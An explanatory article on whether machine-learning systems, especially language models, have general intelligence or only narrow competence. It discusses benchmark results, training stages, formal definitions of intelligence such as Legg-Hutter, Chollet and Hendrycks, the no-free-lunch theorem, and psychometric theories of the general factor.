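# General intelligence, narrow competence and incompetence in machine-learning systems

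## What the dispute is about

Engineers build machine-learning systems by fitting a program's behaviour to data or reward signals instead of writing out rules for it to follow. The best known today are language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about whether such systems have general intelligence, roughly the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, or are only competent at particular tasks. They also disagree about whether a system can be highly intelligent and badly incompetent at the same time.

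Both sides can cite GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that OpenAI released in July 2026. To mark the release, the company used the model to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, as Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose closed loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for more than half a century. In October 2026, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 522 questions about pictures and video clips. A typical question asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why a person in a clip stops running after a bus. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for the human participants.

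Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 53.6% on the picture questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the best score, 55.4%, on the current ranking at Scale Labs, whose parent company helped to build the test.

The human figure partly reflects how the test was made, since reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on its answer. Guo and colleagues also attributed 53% of the models' errors to perception and only 5% to faulty reasoning, so a defender could argue that these systems see poorly but reason well. That would not explain errors on questions that don't require vision. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes one such error. When Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri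 Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they advised him to walk.

### Breadth, understanding and the cost of failure

People who argue over such cases are often asking different questions. One is how wide a system's abilities are. Another is whether the system understands what it processes, with something in it that represents the car and the repair shop, or merely matches words to words. A third is how badly it can fail even as its successes grow. Answering one question does not settle the others, as the examples of a calculator, a chess program and a language model show.

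A pocket calculator has almost no breadth. Nobody thinks it understands numbers, and it fails so rarely that nobody checks for errors. Metz points out that calculators could already add and multiply much faster than a person in the 1960s, but did not replace accountants. They also did no harm in the rest of the accountant's work, because nobody could use them for it.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was about as narrow as a calculator. Howlett notes in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that mathematicians still cite that match as a precedent for AI's results in their own field. It is harder to say whether Deep Blue understood anything. A chess program keeps an exact record of where every piece stands and works out what follows from each move, which amounts to a world model, though only of a chessboard. One could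 reasonably hold that such a program understands chess positions and nothing else. If so, understanding does not require breadth. Learning does not bring breadth either. Programmers wrote most of Deep Blue's rules by hand, while later programs learned chess by playing against themselves, but these were no more able to do an accountant's job, and their failures, like Deep Blue's, were lost games.

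A language model is different on every count. It will attempt nearly any task that a person can put into words. Whether it understands those words is in dispute, and its successes do not settle the matter, however large. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that he had worked with the company's model Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to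 check new results* explains that it is too long for any human to check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after running several independent checking programs. Their certificate is about as strong as evidence of a correct result can be, but it is not evidence on whether Claude understood the mathematics, since the checking programs processed the same proof without understanding it.

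The failures of language models can also do more harm than losing a game, because people give these systems real errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a test of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) on personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. In one task the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. In another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. The best-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, was given three identical runs and completed fewer than half of the tasks every time it tried them. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, made a similar complaint in late November 2026 that a successor model could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working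 out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the combination at issue. It also suggests why failures might do more harm as ability rises, because people delegate more to a system that has impressed them and check its work less.

### How developers train a language model

The training has three stages, and each affects what the model can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the early stages in plain terms in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review.

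Training begins with text prediction. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. (In practice the units are often pieces of words, called tokens.) After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If "deserved" had a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6, and at 0.4 it would have been about 0.9. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, contributed to the error, and a separate program changes them all slightly to reduce it. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. Developers repeat this process over a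 huge collection of web pages, books and video transcripts.

At this stage nobody tells the model which sentences are true, or what a car is. Training tends to strengthen whatever helps the model predict the next word, whether that is a rule of grammar, a fact of geography or a cliché. A large part of the dispute over understanding is about how much knowledge of the world this amounts to.

A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers next train it on conversations and on human feedback. Workers read several responses to the same request and choose the best. Developers commonly train a second network on these choices to predict which response a person would prefer, then adjust the language model towards responses that the second network rates highly. This training teaches chatbots to follow instructions, keep a friendly tone and refuse dangerous requests. The procedure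 rewards approval, which overlaps only partly with correctness.

The most recent stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, a program marks the results, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more probable. Nobody has to supply the method. Metz reports that the technique works well in mathematics and programming, where results can be checked, and less well in creative writing, philosophy and even some of the sciences. This probably explains much of the contrast between models' performance on proofs and on the repair-shop question, but not all of it, because "drive" is also a checkable answer. Presumably hardly anyone had thought to train a model on that question, and the model did not work out the answer from what it had been trained on.

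A language model's breadth comes from the text it is trained on, not the training method. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) set out to train one from scratch on only the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He invented a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one to mark the end, and wrote solved puzzles in it as sentences. A model trained on these sentences predicts the next move by predicting the next word. It can do nothing else, however well it plays. This is narrow competence, which means success confined to a small range of tasks.

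### Test results and underlying ability

Test results can misrepresent a system's ability, which makes it hard to judge how wide its competence is or how bad its failures are. For example, a pupil who knows a great deal of history might fail a history exam because it is written in a language she cannot read. She did fail, but it would be a mistake to infer that she knows no history. The exam did not measure her underlying ability, which is what she could do under fair conditions.

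Whether a language model answers a question correctly can depend on the instructions that accompany it. One popular test question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash. According to *BrainBench* (2026), the company Opper AI asked 53 models, and most recommended walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports results for the same question under different instructions. Given a short instruction to reason in a structured way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a larger check. When the same instruction was placed inside a long prompt like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials, and with another such prompt in none. A tester who had used only the last prompt would have concluded that the model could not work out that the car has to be taken to the car wash.

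Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the same effect on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests that a moment's thought shows to be senseless, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with figures that invite calculation. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of them did so less than 30% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept requests that had made a model fail. The researchers also took models that had noticed the flaw but complied anyway, and asked them about the missing fact without the misleading task. The models could often supply it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing suppresses it.

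Their evidence supports that conclusion about knowledge. They also call the failure one of "elicitation, not competence", which is debatable. The exam's language had nothing to do with the pupil's knowledge of history, but noticing what a request presupposes is a large part of handling it. A driver who can recite the rules of the road but ignores them in traffic is not competent. If competence means reliable success at a kind of task, these models lacked it, whatever information they contained.

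Tests can also overstate a system's competence. In an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data. She also describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

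### Narrow AI and general AI

The founders of the field aimed for general intelligence and did not distinguish between narrow and general AI. In the 1950s, according to an essay in The Yale Review, John McCarthy wanted to call the field "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell argued for "complex information processing". Newell and Simon, with Cliff Shaw, called one of their early programs the General Problem Solver, though it could work only on puzzles that someone had first translated into its formal notation. Over the following decades, the successful programs were mostly built for one job, such as diagnosing infections or playing chess. In the early 2000s, a few researchers, including Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, wanted to return to the older aim and adopted the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. "Narrow AI" became the usual name for everything that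 fell short of it.

People who divided systems into narrow and general assumed that a system built for one task would be good only at that task. Language models are built for one task, predicting the next word, but they are plainly not narrow. People write about nearly everything, and a system trained on their writing learns translation, programming and a good deal of medicine without anyone building in each skill separately.

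People now argue about whether "general" is the right word. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The AI researcher François Chollet had told Metz in the spring that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. At that time, the leading systems could not master any of the unfamiliar puzzles in his test ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. That changed in September, when ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and memory during a test. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but still not proof of AGI, and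 expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Some scholars reject the choice between narrow and general intelligence. In their view, which Mitchell describes, a language model is a cultural technology, like writing, the printing press or the library, that gives people access to what others have already worked out. It is not an individual mind, they argue, so asking whether its intelligence is narrow or general makes no more sense than asking that of a library. One objection to the comparison is that a library does not produce new proofs.

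## What general intelligence could be, and whether anything has it

People who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence often mean different things by the phrase. Psychologists use it for the general factor, a statistic that summarises how far people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. AI researchers have argued largely without reference to that work, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, and have written their own definitions. Some of these are based on success across many environments, some on how efficiently a system learns, and some on comparison with an educated adult.

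### Success in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns it into an equation. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

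The agent's score, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect in an environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They also require that a computer program could describe each environment's behaviour, which may include chance.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its scores over every environment μ:

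Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

They chose this weighting because they think preferring simple explanations is intelligent. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to success in decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

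In clear cases the equation gives sensible results. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and it does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They are less sure about people. Much of the human brain specialises in signals from the human senses, so they allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

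No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. The problem isn't fatal, because Legg and Hutter had offered a definition rather than a test, but the weights are a more serious one.

### How the weights decide the ranking

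Suppose there were only three environments. Agent A does very well in one and badly in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in A's best environment and good in the others.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Agent B's score | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | |
| Weights if K = 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
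| Weights if K = 3, 2, 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2625 | 0.65 |

If environment 1 is the simplest, A's total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.525, slightly higher than B's. If environment 3 is the simplest, B's total is much higher than A's, even though both agents behave the same as before.

Complexities can differ in this way because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a simple environment. The chosen language is called the reference machine. For many purposes the choice matters little, because switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so in the example two bits are enough to reverse the ranking.

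*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of weights can matter. It describes an environment in which one first action leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, and any other leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. The weights can be chosen so that this environment has 99% of the total. An agent that starts with the wrong action then scores at most 0.01, however well it does elsewhere, and every other agent scores at least 0.99. The low-scoring agent can even be AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score under its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

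Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the reference machines that produce such weights in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to pick out a natural one. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate into a standard machine does not help, because someone then has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Contrived examples do not refute that expectation, but nobody has proved it.

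Another option is to drop the weights and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens if all computable environments count. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. So anyone who ranks systems by general intelligence has to decide which environments matter more.

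### Efficient learning

An agent can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without learning anything, if it happens to know what to do from the start. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a huge table. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence of their measure, and reply to Block that they do not care whether an agent uses such a table or a clever algorithm, so long as it succeeds.

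François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed in 2019 to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts this "skill-acquisition efficiency" with performance on particular tasks. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the quick learner is more intelligent by this definition. A fair comparison must also account for the knowledge each program started with, because a program whose designers built in a strategy for the game shows little by learning it quickly. Block's table would do very badly on this definition, since it never learns anything.

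The definition also has a scale of breadth. Chollet distinguishes a system that can handle variations within one task from a system that can adapt across a wide family of related tasks. He calls a system general if it can adapt to unfamiliar tasks across the whole range of human experience. He treats this generality as a matter of degree and deliberately takes humans as the standard. He uses "universality" for the ability to handle any task that could practically arise in the universe.

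Some people doubt that learning efficiency should count at all. Four researchers who argued in Nature in February 2026 that AI already has general intelligence compare two chess masters who play equally well, although one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. The two are equally skilled at chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better at a game new to both, and Chollet wants to measure that ability. Someone choosing a finished tool may reasonably care only about skill, but predicting how a system will cope with a problem it wasn't trained on requires knowing how efficiently it learns.

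### A comparison with an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the authors took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% to the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

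| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

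These figures are more than a year old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain what it learned from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues think users can overlook this because a model can keep track of its work by taking in a very long text at once, such as an entire codebase. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Search tools similarly hide a model's tendency to misremember facts.

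Hendrycks and colleagues admit that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5's total would rise to 66%. If working memory, the two long-term memory abilities and vision counted double, it would fall to 49%. But no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on every ability. GPT-5 also could not reach 100% under any weighting that included memory storage. We can make such comparisons with a list of ten abilities, but not with the set of all computable environments.

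A deeper worry, which Legg and Hutter raised in 2007, is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Examiners can assume that a person who does well on an intelligence test has more than a collection of special tricks for answering test questions. A computer program might have only those tricks and be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions in case a model has trained on them. This makes tricks harder to use, but it does not guarantee that a high score predicts the same things about a machine as about a person.

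Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated adult" to mean a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten areas, a standard that many graduates would presumably not meet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that they do not state whether a system must act on its own or need only perform well when prompted.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people think general intelligence is ruled out by the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

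A small case shows why. Someone is looking for a prize in three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain one, so there are eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others. Whatever order the searcher chooses, opening two boxes will reveal at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements.

But suppose boxes 1 and 2 always match, so that either both contain a prize or neither does. Only four arrangements are now possible. A searcher who opens boxes 1 and 2 finds a prize in two of the four arrangements, while one who opens boxes 1 and 3 finds a prize in three. A searcher who knows the pattern can therefore choose the better strategy.

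The theorem applies only if there is no pattern to exploit, and the world is full of patterns. Objects persist, nearby points in a picture tend to have similar colours, and what happened yesterday is some guide to tomorrow. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics produces unusually simple kinds of data. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight.

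The theorem does show that a learner has to start with some assumptions about the world, and that it will do badly in worlds where those assumptions are false. An AI system could not escape this by choosing among many algorithms, as Yampolskiy suggests it could, because its rule for choosing would be part of one larger algorithm, and the theorem would apply to that. General intelligence in a structured world therefore has to mean having assumptions that suit a very wide range of situations.

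Researchers disagree about how wide the range can be. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground. This would work very badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal does better to remember landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues use the example to explain a disagreement between "realists", who think that intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees, and "pluralists", who think that it is many capacities that can't be compared on a common scale. Realists think the ant and the forest animal have different solutions to the same problem, finding a path, while pluralists deny that the problem is the same.

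Pluralism is a useful warning against reading too much into one total score. But as Oldenburg and colleagues also point out, if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent on its own terms, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A pluralist can still ask how many different tasks a system handles well, and that question is enough for most of the dispute about language models.

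### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed in public over whether human intelligence is general. Hassabis said it is. LeCun has denied it for years, and later wrote a paper with several colleagues in favour of specialisation. In remarks from before 2020, which Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun said that one can speak of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but that "there is no such thing as general intelligence".

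For one of his arguments, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting the million or so nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain, then installing a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but fibres from neighbouring points in the image no longer end up next to each other. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on the original arrangement.

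If LeCun is right, this is a real limit and not just another case of the no-free-lunch theorem, because the scrambled signals still have a pattern. Fibres from neighbouring points would tend to be active together, so a program could in principle work out the original order from the statistics. A human brain could not fully use this pattern, and we have no reason to notice how many other learnable things we can't learn. LeCun argues that we think of ourselves as general because we can't imagine the tasks we are unable to comprehend.

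Chollet notes that people are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than the shortest. They do worse at it than a simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. People are also almost helpless with shapes in four dimensions. Yampolskiy lists tasks that narrow AI programs could already do in 2020 but unaided people could not, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or estimating someone's age from a picture of the retina.

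Yampolskiy concludes that humans do not have general intelligence, partly because he sets an extreme standard: an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. On that definition, one skill beyond us would disqualify us, and he accepts that nothing short of superintelligence would have general intelligence. Chollet's vocabulary is more helpful. The examples show that human intelligence is not universal, but they leave open whether it is general in Chollet's sense, which covers the tasks within human experience.

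Judging humans by human tasks is somewhat circular, and LeCun has a point against anyone who infers from it that human intelligence has no limits. But the standard is still meaningful, because people learned to play chess, prove theorems and fly aircraft, though evolution could not have prepared them for any of these in particular. No other animal that we know of does anything comparable. People have this kind of breadth in mind, though it is far from complete, when they ask whether a language model has general intelligence.

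### The claim that AI already has it

In the Nature commentary of February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answer that question with a plain yes. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the main steps of their argument, to which several philosophers objected in the comments.

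Chen and his co-authors begin with a common informal definition. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that humans have it. They argue that we recognise it in other people from what those people say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that fairness requires us to judge machines in the same way. They say that current language models perform at a level comparable to human experts, which is more than we demand of an ordinary person. They accept that there is no exact threshold for general intelligence, but they think that these models clearly have it.

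Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He cites the look-up table, which would give the right answers without any intelligence. When we judge another person to be intelligent, he argues, we rely on their answers and also on our knowledge that a human brain produced them, one that probably works much as ours does. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick glance is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make imitations.

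This is a good objection to treating behaviour as proof of intelligence, and taking a machine's origin into account is not prejudice. But the objection does not show that language models lack intelligence. Maudlin acknowledges that a table with an answer to every possible question would be larger than the visible universe, so a language model must be doing something other than looking answers up. He also says that language models themselves prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

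Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. The Nature paper acknowledges that language models normally wait for a user to give them a task, but argues that an oracle which answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never did anything else. Conner considers this reply too hasty, and it certainly needs more argument. Still, his requirement is stronger than any in the definitions above. In Legg and Hutter's framework, for example, the agent has to adapt and plan, but the rewards that set its goal come from outside.

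The objection from embodiment is that a system without a body cannot have general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors call this a bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story replies that they have forgotten their own definition. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Conner adds that Hawking did have a body, and that the real reason for requiring one is that an intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it.

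Story's reply works only if controlling a body is a cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors. The Nature article could do the same, though it would have to state this in its definition. Conner's version is harder to dismiss, but it is about feedback rather than bodies, and an AI agent also gets feedback when it edits a program, runs it and reads the error message. How well such an agent adapts, and whether feedback from software is enough to learn about physical things, are empirical questions.

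The weakest premise of the Nature argument is the one about "almost all" cognitive tasks. Answering everyday questions about pictures and video clips is a cognitive task, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out seven months after the commentary, still did far worse at it than people. One defense is that people with serious deficits are still generally intelligent. David Duffy makes this argument in the Daily Nous discussion, comparing a language model's failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder.

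Duffy's comparison is a fair reason not to treat GPT-5's score of 57% on the Hendrycks scale as proof that it lacked general intelligence. The scale measures distance from a highly proficient adult, and a person with severe amnesia would also fall short of the top score. The comparison gives less support to the Nature article, which defines general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do, not by what an impaired person retains. On that definition, each common task that the models fail counts against them.

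## Whether abilities rise together in people, animals and AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests can indicate how well someone would do on many tasks they haven't been tested on. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. *High-performing teams* explains that he had noticed that pupils with high marks in one school subject generally had high marks in the rest, so a pupil who was good at botany would probably also be good at mathematics, music and languages. AI models show a similar pattern, which some researchers see as a sign of general ability.

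### How psychologists extract a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they show no such tendency. Among people, the average correlation between two mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to earlier research summarised in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Negative correlations are rare.

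Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables that would account for these correlations. In the simplest case there is only one, the general factor, which psychologists call g. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. The predicted correlations are:

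| Pair of tests | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and memory | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

In practice, a researcher calculates the loadings from the correlations. Here 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 gives 0.64, which is the square of the vocabulary loading. Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because there are as many loadings to adjust as correlations to explain. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit them all. If a second arithmetic test also had a loading of 0.7 but correlated with the first at 0.8 instead of the predicted 0.49, the researcher would add a narrower factor for arithmetic. Psychologists usually end up with a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow skills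 at the bottom.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (the spread between people) that the factor accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. In real human data, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. This sum, called the first component, tends to account for a higher share of the variance because it also includes variation specific to each test. For the three tests above, it would account for about 66% of the variance instead of 50%.

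### Gardner's separate intelligences

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the idea of one general ability and proposed seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself.

People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster mental processing, so a verbal test helps predict how someone will do on a spatial one. This result doesn't depend on one psychologist's choice of questions. David Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

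This is strong evidence that the abilities ordinary tests measure are not independent. It is weaker evidence about music, bodily control or self-knowledge, which those tests mostly leave out. Gardner also has a point that a single score hides useful information, since the general factor leaves half or more of the variance unexplained. A general factor is compatible with real differences between a person's verbal and spatial abilities.

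### One cause, shared processes or mutual help

The general factor, g, summarises the correlations but does not explain them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ways of interpreting such a summary. Several thermometers agree because the temperature affects all of them. An economic index also summarises many figures, but it does not cause any company's success. Researchers disagree about whether g is more like a temperature or an index.

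Spearman thought the general factor caused abilities to rise together, and spoke of a "general mental energy". Later candidates for the cause include the brain's processing speed and a particular network of brain regions. The main objection is that researchers have not agreed on the cause after a century of research. Van der Maas and colleagues also warn that one factor in the scores does not imply one intelligence module in the brain.

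Another explanation is that every test draws on several mental processes and that different tests share some of them. If two tests each depend equally on ten unrelated processes and share five of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5, even though none of the processes is general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway (2016) developed a modern version of this idea in *Process Overlap Theory*. They give a special role to the processes that control attention and working memory, because so many tasks need them. Someone who keeps losing track of a question will do badly whether it is about words or shapes. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, in this theory, strength in one general process cannot make up for weakness in another, while processes specific to one domain, such as language, can compensate for each other.

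Critics of the older version pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although narrow tests should share few processes with other tests. They also noted that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, two similar tasks, often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Kovacs and Conway argue that their own version predicts which tests should correlate most.

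Van der Maas and colleagues favour a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. They borrowed their equation from models of species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. The sum runs over all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability i benefits from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

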